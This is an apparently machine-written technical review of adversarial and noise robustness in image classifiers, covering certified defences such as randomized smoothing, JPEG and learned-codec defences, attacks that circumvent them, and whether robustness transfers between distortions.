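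The bound limits the distance from noisy images to the nearest error, but it does not limit that distance for the clean image. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier is correct everywhere within 5.71 of a clean image and wrong everywhere beyond. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies lie more than 5.71 from the clean image, so the classifier gets them wrong. A typical noisy copy lies 5.54 from the clean image and therefore only 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires. The clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error, about 25 times as far as the half-space formula predicts.

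The nearest error can also be much closer than the formula predicts. A small pocket of errors right beside the clean image could barely affect the error rate in noise, because random noise would hardly ever land in it. For clean images, the link between noise errors and adversarial examples therefore depends on experiments showing that the boundary is roughly flat.

To compare networks with the theoretical limit, Ford and colleagues made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and ran 200 steps of PGD from each copy to find a nearby error. For all five networks they tested, the median distances to these errors were close to the limit. PGD may miss the nearest error, so the true distances could be somewhat smaller. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased the distances mainly by reducing the error rate in noise.

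### Turning the formula into a guarantee

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained a proof of robustness, which no attack can give, by changing the classifier. Their method adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, runs a base network on each copy and returns the most common label. If the base network gives that label with probability p, and p is more than one half, then no perturbation with an L2 length below

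R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. This is the half-space formula again, with μ = 1 − p. Ford and colleagues use it to predict where the base network's nearest error lies, while Cohen and colleagues use it to prove that the smoothed classifier's answer is constant within a certain radius.

In the proof, a perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by ‖δ‖₂, which may lower the label's probability. Among base networks that give the label with probability p before the shift, the probability falls most for one with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. There it drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Because this is the worst case, the guarantee requires no assumption about the real network's boundary. It is also the best possible guarantee if only p is known about the base network.

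For example, if σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, then R = 0.25 × 2.326 = 0.58. On a 224 × 224 image, an L∞ perturbation of size ε can have an L2 length of up to 388ε. An L2 radius of 0.58 therefore covers all L∞ perturbations only up to ε = 0.0015, or about 0.4/255, which is less than half of one pixel level. On a 32 × 32 image, the same radius covers L∞ perturbations up to 2.7/255.

A larger σ increases the radius for a given p, but also makes the noisy copies harder to classify and so lowers p. Larger images can tolerate more noise. If an image has four times as many pixels along each side, averaging 4 × 4 blocks cuts the noise to a quarter, so a base network can handle four times the σ. Cohen and colleagues point out that the L2 radius can therefore grow with resolution. The L∞ guarantee does not grow, because √d is also four times as large.

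In practice, p has to be estimated, which Cohen and colleagues did from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image on a single graphics card. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the method can certify a radius of only about 3.8σ, because a sample of that size is too small to rule out a very low error rate.

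### The best certified results

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and is guaranteed to keep labeling correctly under any perturbation within that radius. The original smoothed ImageNet classifiers had a certified accuracy of 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5 and 37% at a radius of 1.0.

Later methods improved on this by removing the noise before classification. A diffusion model, a generative network trained to denoise images, cleans each noisy copy, and an ordinary classifier then labels it. The guarantee still holds because the diffusion model and the classifier together count as the base network. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes this combination as the state of the art and builds on it.

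The diffusion model sometimes misestimates the noise and produces a misleading picture. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, used gradients to find noise that led to especially misleading pictures, then trained the classifier on those pictures. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet was 74% at a radius of 0.5 and 64% at 1.0, much better than the 2019 results. They certified only 100 images, so the 74% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

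Another approach avoids random sampling by limiting how fast the network's scores can change. A function has a Lipschitz constant of at most K if moving an image by an L2 distance t never changes the function's output by more than Kt. If a two-class network decides by the sign of its score, no perturbation with an L2 norm below |score|/K can change its answer. For a linear classifier with weights w, K is ‖w‖₂ and |score|/K is the exact distance to the decision boundary. For a deep network, multiplying bounds on the layers' Lipschitz constants usually gives a K far too large to be useful.

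Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) kept the limit tight in *LipNeXt* by building a network from operations that preserve or reduce distances, such as rotations of the feature vectors and sideways shifts of the feature maps. They scaled it to two billion parameters. Its guarantees are certain, whereas those from smoothing have a small probability of error. However, its certified accuracy on ImageNet is lower than smoothing's at the one radius the methods share.

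| L2 radius on ImageNet | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | Hu and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | not reported | not reported | 41.2% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% | not reported |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% | 22.4% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 40% | not reported |
| 3.0 | 12% | 29% | not reported |

Each column combines models tuned for different radii, so no single classifier achieves all of its figures. On CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues reach 81.7% at a radius of 0.14 and 55.8% at 0.42, using extra training images from a generative model. Hedayatnia and colleagues reach 62.8% at 0.5 and 46.6% at 1.0. Their method helps mainly at larger radii, since a 2019 method that combined smoothing with adversarial training had already reached 63.4% at 0.5.

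Randomized smoothing still takes a lot of computation. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that it usually requires 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per image. They replace most of these runs with a calculation that treats the network's features as linear near the image, which reduces the computation nearly tenfold. The resulting certificates are only as reliable as that approximation. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) presents a method that is 9 to 12 times faster than diffusion-based smoothing and outperforms the other leading methods in its comparison, except those that use diffusion models.

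The largest L2 radius in the table, 3.0, guarantees robustness on a 224 × 224 image only to L∞ perturbations of up to 2/255, and only 29% of the test images have that guarantee. Attacks on ImageNet networks commonly allow perturbations of up to 4/255.

### How far errors lie from the true class boundary

The half-space formula relates the error rate in noise to the distance of the nearest error, but it does not explain why a network makes errors so close to images that any person would find easy. Ordinary mistakes often involve ambiguous images, such as a badly written 7 that could be a 1. If adversarial errors were of the same kind, they too should occur mostly near the true class boundary, where the correct label changes.

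Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, tested this on synthetic images because nobody knows where the true boundary lies for natural photographs. They generated 60 × 60 grey pictures of a curve, and the task was to decide whether the curve crossed itself. A program drew each curve from a list of numbers, called its latent code, and computed the correct label. The researchers could therefore estimate a picture's distance from the true boundary by finding the smallest change to its latent code that altered the correct label.

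A network trained on 66 million of these pictures classified 98.75% of new ones correctly. Its ordinary errors were mostly on hard cases. About 53% of the misclassified pictures were within 0.01875 of the true boundary, measured in the latent code, compared with 6% of all pictures.

Adversarial PGD perturbations of the pixels with an L2 length of 0.15, which are very hard to see, reduced accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%. The attack could succeed on nearly any picture, and the pictures it succeeded on were about as far from the true boundary as pictures in general. Many of them showed an obvious crossing that the network no longer detected.

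Kindermans and Staats then let the attacker change only the latent code, so every altered image was still a genuine picture of a curve. Accuracy never fell below 94.8%, and the misclassified pictures tended to be nearer the true boundary than typical ones. Most of the network's vulnerability therefore came from pixel patterns the drawing program would never produce.

Adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.08 to the training images put such patterns in the training data. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose to 92.84%, and the remaining errors clustered near the true boundary, much like ordinary mistakes.

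These results probably overstate how well noise training would work on photographs. The network trained on about 55 times as many images as ImageNet provides, all correctly labeled. Kindermans and Staats also found the task harder at higher resolution. With 120 × 120 pictures and a perturbation twice as long, which keeps the change per pixel the same, the noise-trained network's accuracy was 88.52%.

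Adversarial errors may be a consequence of errors on noisy images, as Ford and colleagues claim in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, but the synthetic experiment shows that they do not resemble the errors a network makes on clean images. The success of noise training is consistent with the half-space formula. By that formula, an image whose nearest error is 0.15 away should be misclassified in about 3% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08, so a network that gets nearly all of those copies right should have few errors that close.

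## Compression combined with noise or with an attack

Many images undergo more than one distortion. A camera's sensor adds noise before its software saves a JPEG, and a website may compress a picture that an attacker has already altered. The order matters because compression involves rounding. If C(x) is the image x after compression and decompression, and δ is a perturbation, then compressing the perturbed image gives C(x + δ), which generally differs from C(x) + δ, the result of perturbing the compressed image.

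Suppose a DCT coefficient is 37, the quantisation step is 16 and the perturbation adds 0.2. If the perturbation is added before compression, 37.2 rounds to 32 and the perturbation disappears. If it is added after compression, 37 rounds to 32 and the perturbation raises it to 32.2. A coefficient of 39.9 also ends at 32.2 if the perturbation is added after compression, but if it is added before, the coefficient becomes 40.1 and rounds to 48.

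### Noise, then JPEG

The noisy images in ImageNet-C are stored as lightly compressed JPEG files, but the benchmark's code can also add the noise in memory, just before classification. Ford and colleagues tested an Inception v3 network trained on Gaussian noise both ways. At the highest severity, its accuracy was 57% with noise added in memory and 10% on the stored files. In one example, the network recognised a noisy space shuttle with 99% confidence but classified the stored version as a submarine, although a person can hardly tell the two images apart.

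The table compares this network with an ordinary Inception v3. The first four rows are averages over the five severities.

| Distortion | In memory: ordinary | In memory: noise-trained | Stored: ordinary | Stored: noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Shot noise | 38.7% | 67.5% | 34.3% | 38.8% |
| Defocus blur | 40.3% | 43.4% | 31.1% | 32.9% |
| Glass blur | 26.4% | 39.4% | 19.3% | 29.8% |
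| Fog, severity 5 | 51.0% | 39.6% | 42.9% | 40.3% |
| Reduced contrast, severity 3 | 53.9% | 47.6% | 42.0% | 42.4% |

Training on noise raised accuracy under Gaussian noise by 27.2 points in memory but by only 3.7 points on the stored files. Someone who used only the stored files would conclude that noise training barely works, even against noise, and would miss most of its side effects. Noise training lowered accuracy on the most severe fog by 11.4 points in memory but by only 2.5 points on the stored files. Most of its gain on glass blur, however, remained on the stored files.

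JPEG probably hurts the noise-trained network because compressed noise is no longer uncorrelated. Colour subsampling alone has a large effect. Before compression, each colour value of each pixel has its own independent error with variance σ². The brightness error at a pixel has variance (0.299² + 0.587² + 0.114²)σ² = 0.447σ², and subsampling leaves it alone. But the encoder averages the colour differences over each 2 × 2 square, so the four pixels then share one colour error. Ignoring clipping and quantisation, the error in each of red, green and blue has variance

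0.447σ² + (1 − 0.447)σ²/4 = 0.585σ²

The errors in the red values of two pixels in the same square now have a correlation of 0.24, and the red and green errors at a single pixel have a correlation of 0.57. The coloured specks have become greyer. The noise has only 59% of its original energy, yet the network trained on noise does much worse, so the size of the noise can't explain the drop.

Quantisation adds more correlation, especially at low quality settings. In a flat grey area, noise of σ = 0.04 gives each brightness coefficient a random error with a standard deviation of about 6.8. At quality 50, the highest frequencies have steps of around 100, so rounding removes their noise completely. A coefficient with a step of 16 exceeds the rounding threshold of 8 about 24% of the time, and is then rounded to 16 or −16. The remaining noise is a scattering of low-frequency waves, each covering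 a whole block.

Light compression may not be the only difference between the two versions of the benchmark. The ordinary network lost 9 points on defocus-blurred images, which have little fine detail left for JPEG to remove. *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning* (2020) reports that compressing clean ImageNet pictures at quality 80 lowered a ResNet-101's accuracy by only about 0.1 points. Resizing might explain part of the gap, because Inception v3 normally takes images of 299 × 299 pixels and the stored files are 224 × 224. Enlarging a noisy picture also makes the errors in neighbouring pixels correlated, so it could harm a noise-trained network in much the same way.

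Because of these results, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) lists separate scores for in-memory and stored images for most of its corruptions. CIFAR-10-C doesn't have this problem, because its files hold uncompressed pixel values. Ford and colleagues found that training with noise of σ up to 0.1 raised accuracy on its shot-noise images from 59.3% to 91.8%.

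Noise also makes images harder to compress, because independent noise has no pattern that a codec could store compactly. In *Neural Image Compression*, Lieberman, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2023) compressed distorted photographs with JPEG, JPEG2000 and several learned codecs, then compared the decoded pictures with the distorted inputs. Clean photographs reached a PSNR of 28 to 42 dB, depending on the number of bits. With the mildest shot noise the PSNR was in the low 20s, and with the most severe no codec exceeded 14 dB. The number of bits made little difference for the noisy photographs.

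A codec that fails to reproduce noise may still bring the picture closer to the clean original. Lieberman and colleagues also found that learned codecs removed high-frequency noise better than JPEG and JPEG2000 did. They attribute this to the codecs' training on clean photographs, which have little energy at high frequencies.

The codecs also produced different errors at the same PSNR. On clean photographs compressed to about 36.8 dB, one learned codec mainly distorted high frequencies, JPEG2000 distorted low and middle ones, and another learned codec, ELIC, spread its error almost evenly across frequencies. Two pictures with the same PSNR could therefore affect a network differently if it is sensitive to particular frequencies.

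### Attack, then JPEG

If compression can remove noise, it might also remove an adversarial perturbation, so a defender could compress every image before classifying it. Dziugaite and colleagues suggested a geometric reason why this could work. Nearly all the images that a network learns from are JPEGs, which form a restricted set within the space of all images. A perturbation almost certainly moves an image out of that set, into a region where the network's behavior was not constrained by training. Compressing the image again would return it to the set.

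To test this, they attacked OverFeat, an early ImageNet network, with the gradient-sign method and compressed the results at quality 75.

| L∞ budget | Accuracy after the attack | After the attack and compression |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% |

Accuracy on clean images was 58%, so compression undid most of the damage at the smallest budget but little of it at the largest. In one example, an attack with a budget of 1/255 caused the network to label a photograph of an agama lizard "rock crab", and compression restored the label "agama" with 96% confidence.

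The quantisation steps help explain the pattern. Changing every pixel value by one level changes the brightness coefficients by a root mean square of at most one, while the steps at quality 75 range from 5 to 61. Rounding therefore removes most of the change, especially at high frequencies, where many coefficients are close to zero. With a budget of 10/255, the root mean square change can be as large as 10, which is more than the step for many low frequencies, so much of the perturbation survives.

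The shuffling experiment by Dziugaite and colleagues shows that JPEG did more than add a disturbance of a suitable size. Against adversarial perturbations of size 1/255, accuracy was 48% with real compression, 23% with no defence and 7% with the shuffled compression error.

Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017), in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, extended the defence by training networks on compressed images. They started from an ordinary network and trained nine versions of it, each at a different JPEG quality from 100 down to 20. Each version classified the incoming image at all nine qualities, and the final label was the most common of the 81 results. The attacks were the gradient-sign method and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest L2 change that crosses the decision boundary.

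| Images | Ordinary network | 81 votes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 82.9% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-10, gradient sign, ε = 0.02 | 29.0% | 79.6% |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 27.4% | 82.7% |
| Traffic signs, clean | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| Traffic signs, gradient sign, ε = 0.08 | 41.0% | 73.4% |
| Traffic signs, DeepFool | 68.2% | 91.7% |

The recoveries in the table are impressive, but the attacks were designed against the ordinary network, without accounting for compression or voting. DeepFool's perturbations are especially fragile because they move the image barely past the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, much of their effect disappeared even at quality 100, where every quantisation step is 1. Das and colleagues suspect that colour subsampling, which their software applies at every quality, removed the perturbations.

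Stronger compression removes more of a perturbation but also more of the picture. *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning* reports that ResNet-101's accuracy on clean images fell from 76.9% to 75.8% at quality 50 and to 66.1% at quality 10. The best setting therefore depends on the size of the attack. Aydemir and colleagues found that JPEG worked best against gradient-sign perturbations of 5/255 when the PSNR between the attacked image before and after compression was 28 dB. Against perturbations of 20/255, it worked best at 23 dB.

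### Amount or kind of distortion

Aydemir and colleagues also compared JPEG with JPEG2000 at equal PSNR, using four attacks and four levels of compression. JPEG2000 gave higher accuracy in nine of the sixteen comparisons, JPEG in six, and they tied in one. The difference is small, even though the two methods compress images quite differently.

Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, conclude that in defences that distort the image, the amount of distortion matters more than its kind. They compared Gaussian noise, uniform noise and three deterministic methods: discarding frequencies, reducing the number of colour levels, and compressing by matrix factorisation. They varied the strength of each and plotted accuracy on attacked images against the L2 length of the change made by the defence. The curves were much alike and peaked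 at similar lengths. Accuracy rose from 0% without a defence to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet.

This seems to contradict the shuffling experiment, in which two errors of the same length gave 48% and 7%, but the two studies used different attacks. Dziedzic and Krishnan used attacks tuned to keep the perturbation as small as possible, which leaves the image just past the boundary, where almost any further change may restore the label. A gradient-sign attack uses the full perturbation size it is allowed and may move the image much further past the boundary. Dziugaite and colleagues also tested their shuffled error at only one strength. The 2020 conclusion may therefore hold only for attacks that minimize the perturbation.

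Even for those attacks, a flat decision boundary can't explain the recovery. Gaussian noise is equally likely to push an image toward such a boundary or away from it, so it would bring back an image lying just beyond the boundary less than half the time. A recovery to 85% requires the correct region to surround the adversarial image on most sides. Dziedzic and Krishnan found evidence of such a shape in the network's output, which curved about ten times more sharply around adversarial images than around the originals.

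The similarity between defences also helps the attacker, who doesn't need to know which one is in use. Dziedzic and Krishnan computed perturbations on CIFAR-10 against a defence that adds Laplace noise, which has more extreme values than Gaussian noise, and then tested the same perturbations on other defences. Accuracy was 3% with frequency compression, 24% with Gaussian noise and 39% with uniform noise, compared with 93.6% on clean images without a defence.

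### Attacks that account for compression

JPEG hinders attacks that follow gradients because its rounding step is a staircase function, which is flat almost everywhere. The gradient is therefore zero at almost every point and gives the attacker no information about how to change the image. This is an example of gradient masking, in which a defence makes adversarial perturbations harder to find without removing them.

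Attackers can get a usable gradient through compression in three ways. They can replace the rounding step with a smooth curve, compress the image normally but compute the gradient as if compression had changed nothing, or train a second network to imitate the codec and use that network's gradient. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tried all three on an ImageNet ResNet-50 that received JPEG-compressed images.

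| Attack on ResNet-50 behind JPEG | L∞ budget of 4/255 | L∞ budget of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the compression | 65.68% | 60.76% |
| Treats compression as no change | 18.70% | 10.01% |
| Uses a smooth version of JPEG | 8.72% | 5.19% |
| Uses a network that imitates JPEG | 5.19% | 0.24% |

Accuracy on clean images was 70.30%. JPEG protects well only against an attacker who ignores it, and the last row shows that almost none of the protection remains when the attack accounts for compression. Dziedzic and Krishnan found the same effect with frequency compression on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell from as much as 50% to 0% once the attack used the defence's gradient. In general, most of the apparent gain has disappeared in evaluations that account for the compression step.

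Repeated compression shows how masking can mislead. In *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025), an earlier study by the same group, accuracy under attack kept rising as the researchers compressed and decompressed each image up to 50 times at quality 95. Saving a JPEG again with the same settings barely changes it, so the later rounds could hardly have removed much more of the perturbation, but they did add more rounding for the attacker's gradient to pass through. In *Keep It Real*, Räber and colleagues computed the attack through fewer rounds than the defence used, and accuracy dropped sharply.

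Compression can still make an attack harder. *DRIFT* (2026) describes an attack on models that control robots from camera images, in which the attacker places a printed-looking patch in the scene. JPEG at quality 50 cut the attack's success rate to 2%, and including JPEG in the attack's search raised it to 28.7%. That is still much lower than the success rate without JPEG, although a better search might raise it further.

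### Learned codecs as a defence

Some learned codecs resisted attack much better than JPEG. Räber and colleagues attribute the difference to realism, which is how closely the decoded pictures, as a group, resemble natural photographs. They distinguish realism from distortion, the average distance between a decoded picture and its original. Texture invented by a codec can therefore increase both realism and distortion.

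Two of the codecs, MRIC and CRDR, have an adjustable level of realism. Another, HiFiC, is a realistic counterpart of the codec Hyperprior. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy on images passed through each codec, under the most effective attack that Räber and colleagues tried on that codec.

| Codec | Clean images | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.30% | 5.19% | 0.24% |
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 0.98% | 0.02% |
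| HiFiC | 61.53% | 11.83% | 6.65% |
| ELIC | 60.03% | 16.43% | 4.98% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 16.30% | 8.60% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 34.50% | 21.18% |
| MRIC, low realism | 52.80% | 26.68% | 12.20% |
| MRIC, high realism | 63.06% | 39.00% | 21.10% |

Making a codec more realistic improved the classifier's accuracy in every case. Räber and colleagues suggest that this is because realistic images resemble the classifier's training images, whereas JPEG images, with their blocks and ripples, do not. They also suggest that a realistic codec replaces fine texture with its own, which may cover up the adversarial perturbation. But realism can't be the only factor, because at 4/255 the classifier was more than twice as accurate with MRIC at low realism as with the realistic HiFiC.

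Masking is the obvious alternative explanation, and it does explain the Hyperprior result. Under a direct gradient attack at 4/255, accuracy behind Hyperprior was 78.84%, as if there had been no attack. Random numbers worked equally well in place of its gradient, so the real gradient was useless to the attacker. Attacking through the imitation network instead reduced accuracy to 0.98%. For CRDR, the direct gradient was usually the attacker's best option, so it contained useful information. Räber and colleagues also found that the loss around attacked images was about six times rougher with CRDR than without a codec, but no rougher at high realism than at low. Some masking therefore seems likely at both settings, but it doesn't explain the difference between them.

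The absolute figures are probably too high because most of the attacks used only 10 steps. Räber and colleagues ran longer attacks on CRDR with 5,000 images.

| PGD steps at 4/255 | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% |

The advantage of realism survives, but accuracy at high realism falls by nearly half. At 8/255, it falls from 24.4% to 6.5%. The paper reports no similar test of MRIC, so MRIC's 39% may also depend on the short attack. MRIC was also tested against fewer types of attack, none of which used an imitation network.

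Another limitation is that the realistic codecs lower accuracy on clean images. It was 62% to 63% behind them, compared with about 79% behind Hyperprior, which alters the picture much less. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the same paper had similar clean accuracy, 62.4%, and kept 33.2% under a 10-step attack at 4/255 without a codec. When Räber and colleagues combined the two approaches by putting CRDR in front of eleven of the most robust published classifiers, accuracy fell for every one.

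### JPEG, then attack

If an image is compressed after it is attacked, the attacker has to find a perturbation that survives compression. A perturbation added after compression reaches the classifier intact. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* that compressing first also makes the image itself easier to attack.

They compress an image with JPEG, decode it, and then run an ordinary attack on the decoded pixels. The attack's budget limits the distance from the compressed image, so the distance from the original can be larger, because it also includes the compression error. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a gradient-sign attack left 52.5% accuracy on ordinary images and 32.6% on compressed ones. PGD left 9.7% and 1.0%, respectively.

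The paper says that the budgets were identical, but its list of default settings shows otherwise.

| Attack | On ordinary images | On JPEG images |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient sign | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 |
| PGD | ε = 2/255 (about 0.008), 5 steps | ε = 0.02, 10 steps |

If the ImageNet experiments used these defaults, the attacks on compressed images had at least twice the budget, which could explain much of the difference. It is uncertain whether they did, because the reported PSNR for the gradient-sign attack on ordinary images is about 14 dB, which would require a budget of at least 0.19. The ImageNet results therefore can't show how much of the extra damage came from compression.

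A separate experiment does use matched budgets. It measures the accuracy of a ResNet-18 under gradient-sign attacks on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

| Budget ε | Ordinary images | JPEG images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42.1% | 38.2% | 3.9 points |
| 0.04 | 22.8% | 19.5% | 3.3 points |
| 0.06 | 10.0% | 8.5% | 1.6 points |
| 0.08 | 4.5% | 3.8% | 0.7 points |

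The effect is small here. Evans and colleagues write that the gap grows with the budget. It does grow as a share of the remaining accuracy, from about 9% to 16%, but it shrinks in percentage points. Compression alone causes some misclassifications, which could explain differences of this size even if compression doesn't make the classifier more vulnerable to attack. The budget labels also conflict, because the two results listed at 0.06 appear in another table at 0.03.

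Other results in the paper suggest that compression does not always make attacks more effective. In the main CIFAR-100 comparison, PGD reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 0.01% on ordinary images but only to 4.73% on JPEG images. For a ResNet-50, the figures were 0.12% and 8.91%.

The best evidence for amplification comes from six adversarially trained CIFAR-100 networks, tested with a stated budget of 8/255. Accuracy on compressed images was 7 to 9 points lower under the gradient-sign attack and 4 to 8 points lower under PGD. But the paper doesn't give these networks' accuracy on compressed images without an attack, so compression alone could again account for the drop.

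Evans and colleagues attribute amplification to "decision space reduction", in which compression shrinks the region around an image where the classifier gives the correct label. They varied 100 images along two directions, one of them the gradient, and found that this region shrank as JPEG quality fell. But they compressed each image after perturbing it, which gives C(x + δ), whereas their attack perturbs an image that is already compressed, which gives C(x) + δ.

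They also offer a mathematical argument, Proposition 1, about the robust radius r, the distance to the nearest image that the classifier gets wrong. Let m be the margin by which the correct label's score leads after compression. Suppose that compression can stretch distances by a factor of at most L_C, and that the classifier can change the margin by at most L_f times the distance moved. The proposition then claims that

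r ≤ m / (L_f L_C)

The assumptions imply the reverse inequality. A perturbation of length t can reduce the margin by at most L_f L_C t, so bringing the margin to zero requires a perturbation of length at least m / (L_f L_C). Hence r ≥ m / (L_f L_C). Suppose the margin is 1 and falls by 1 for each unit moved towards the boundary, so the true radius is 1. If the margin can change ten times as fast in some other part of the neighbourhood, L_f L_C is 10. The proposition would then give a radius of at most 0.1, which is wrong, whereas the correct inequality gives only a lower bound of 0.1.

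A smaller margin after compression therefore weakens the guarantee but doesn't prove that a smaller perturbation would cause an error. JPEG also violates the guarantee's assumptions near a rounding threshold, where an arbitrarily small change in a coefficient can change its rounded value by a whole step, so no finite L_C exists.

Evans and colleagues show clearly that the order of attack and compression matters. On CIFAR-100, a gradient-sign attack reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 79.3% to 23.4%. Compressing the attacked images raised accuracy to 45.9%, whereas attacking images that were already compressed left it at 8.5%. The conflicting labels make the size of the gap uncertain, and the attacker in the first case did not account for the later compression. The order depends on where the attacker has access. Someone who uploads a picture to a website acts before the site compresses it,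 while someone who can alter the decoded image before it reaches the classifier acts afterwards.

### The worst case in JPEG's coefficients

An attacker can also work directly with the coefficients that JPEG uses. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, define a JPEG attack by limiting how much each coefficient may change:

‖JPEG(x) − JPEG(x′)‖∞ ≤ ε

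Here JPEG(x) is the transformed image before quantisation. PGD searches for the most harmful coefficients within the limit, and an inverse transform turns them back into pixels. The forward transform loses some information, so several images can have the same coefficients, and the inverse returns one of them.

The result differs greatly from an ordinary JPEG error, even if the coefficients change by similar amounts. Rounding with a step of 16 changes each coefficient by at most 8, and the picture determines the size and sign of the change. An attacker with a limit of 8 can choose any change between −8 and 8 for every coefficient. The attacker can also add a pattern to a block of uniform mid-grey, which rounding leaves untouched.

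A limit on coefficients is also not equivalent to a limit of the same size on pixels. If all 64 coefficients in a block change by 8, the root-mean-square change in the pixels is 8 levels. But the attacker can choose the signs so that the cosine waves reinforce one another at a single pixel, which then changes by about 56 levels. An L∞ limit of 8 levels on the pixels would forbid this.

To make different types of attack comparable, Kang and colleagues choose the range of budgets for each type based on the attack's effects. At the smallest budget, a network trained against the attack should be about as accurate as one trained on unaltered images. At the largest, the attack should either substantially lower the accuracy of a network trained against it or change the picture enough to confuse a person. For the JPEG attack on 224 × 224 images, they chose six budgets from 0.03125 to 1, measured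 in the units of their transform.

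## Whether robustness to one distortion carries over to another

Training a network on a distortion usually makes it more accurate on images with that distortion. Whether the benefit extends to other distortions is harder to establish, and two papers from 2019 seem to give opposite answers. Ford and colleagues describe errors on noisy images and adversarial errors as "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon". *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici) concludes that the two kinds of robustness are independent.

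### The two readings

Ford and colleagues' view follows from the half-space formula, in which the error rate in noise predicts the distance to the nearest error. If errors in noise and adversarial errors lie beyond the same boundary, training that pushes the boundary away should reduce both. Their measurements agree. On average, noise training and adversarial training each raised the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and each increased the distance to the nearest error. Noise training raised the noise level more than adversarial training did but increased the distance less.

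For this reason, Ford and colleagues recommend also testing adversarial defences on common corruptions. They report that such tests can expose defences that only mask the gradient. That makes sense, because hiding the gradient from an attacker doesn't improve accuracy on noisy images.

Laugros and colleagues looked at a wider range of distortions. They started with 17 that occur in industrial uses of image recognition and narrowed these to ten. They scored each one by dividing a network's accuracy on distorted images by its accuracy on clean ones, so a score of 1 means the distortion does not reduce accuracy. They dropped JPEG compression and colour quantisation because an ordinary network scored above 0.97 on both. They also kept only one kind of noise and one kind of blur, since training on any one kind had improved the scores on the others.

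The task was to sort ImageNet pictures into birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish, with 10,000 pictures of each. An ordinary ResNet-18 was 83% accurate on clean pictures. Laugros and colleagues trained a second ResNet-18 on all ten distortions, and others on adversarial examples with an L∞ budget that varied at random from about 1 to 13 levels out of 255. The table gives scores for three of the networks on five of the ten distortions and under two white-box attacks.

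| Test images | Ordinary | Trained on ten distortions | Trained on PGD examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Reduced contrast | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Changed brightness | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Shifted position | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Mean of all ten distortions | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Gradient-sign attack | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| PGD attack | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

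Training on the ten distortions gave practically no protection against attack, even when the PGD perturbations were computed on a different network. On those, the score stayed at 0.73, compared with 0.98 for the network trained on PGD examples.

But scores at a fixed budget can miss a small improvement. Even the smallest budget in this experiment is large compared with the distances Ford and colleagues searched. For a linear classifier with normally distributed weights and 224 × 224 images, it has the same effect as an L2 perturbation of length 1.5 in the most harmful direction, while Ford and colleagues stopped searching for errors at a distance of 1. If training moved the nearest error from 0.2 to 1.0, they would record a fivefold improvement, but Laugros and colleagues would still record a score near zero.

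The claim that adversarial training does not affect robustness to common distortions rests on the mean score, which stayed at 0.85 because gains and losses on individual distortions nearly cancelled. Adversarial training raised the score for Gaussian noise by 0.14 and for blur by 0.16, but lowered the scores for contrast, brightness and position by 0.07 to 0.12. These changes are too large for the two kinds of robustness to be unrelated.

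The mean also depends on which distortions are in the list. If Laugros and colleagues had kept the two kinds of noise and three kinds of blur that they removed as duplicates, and adversarial training had improved those scores as much as the noise and blur scores they did keep, the mean of the 15 scores would have been about 0.05 higher. They had a good reason to remove the duplicates, but no list of distortions has a single correct balance.

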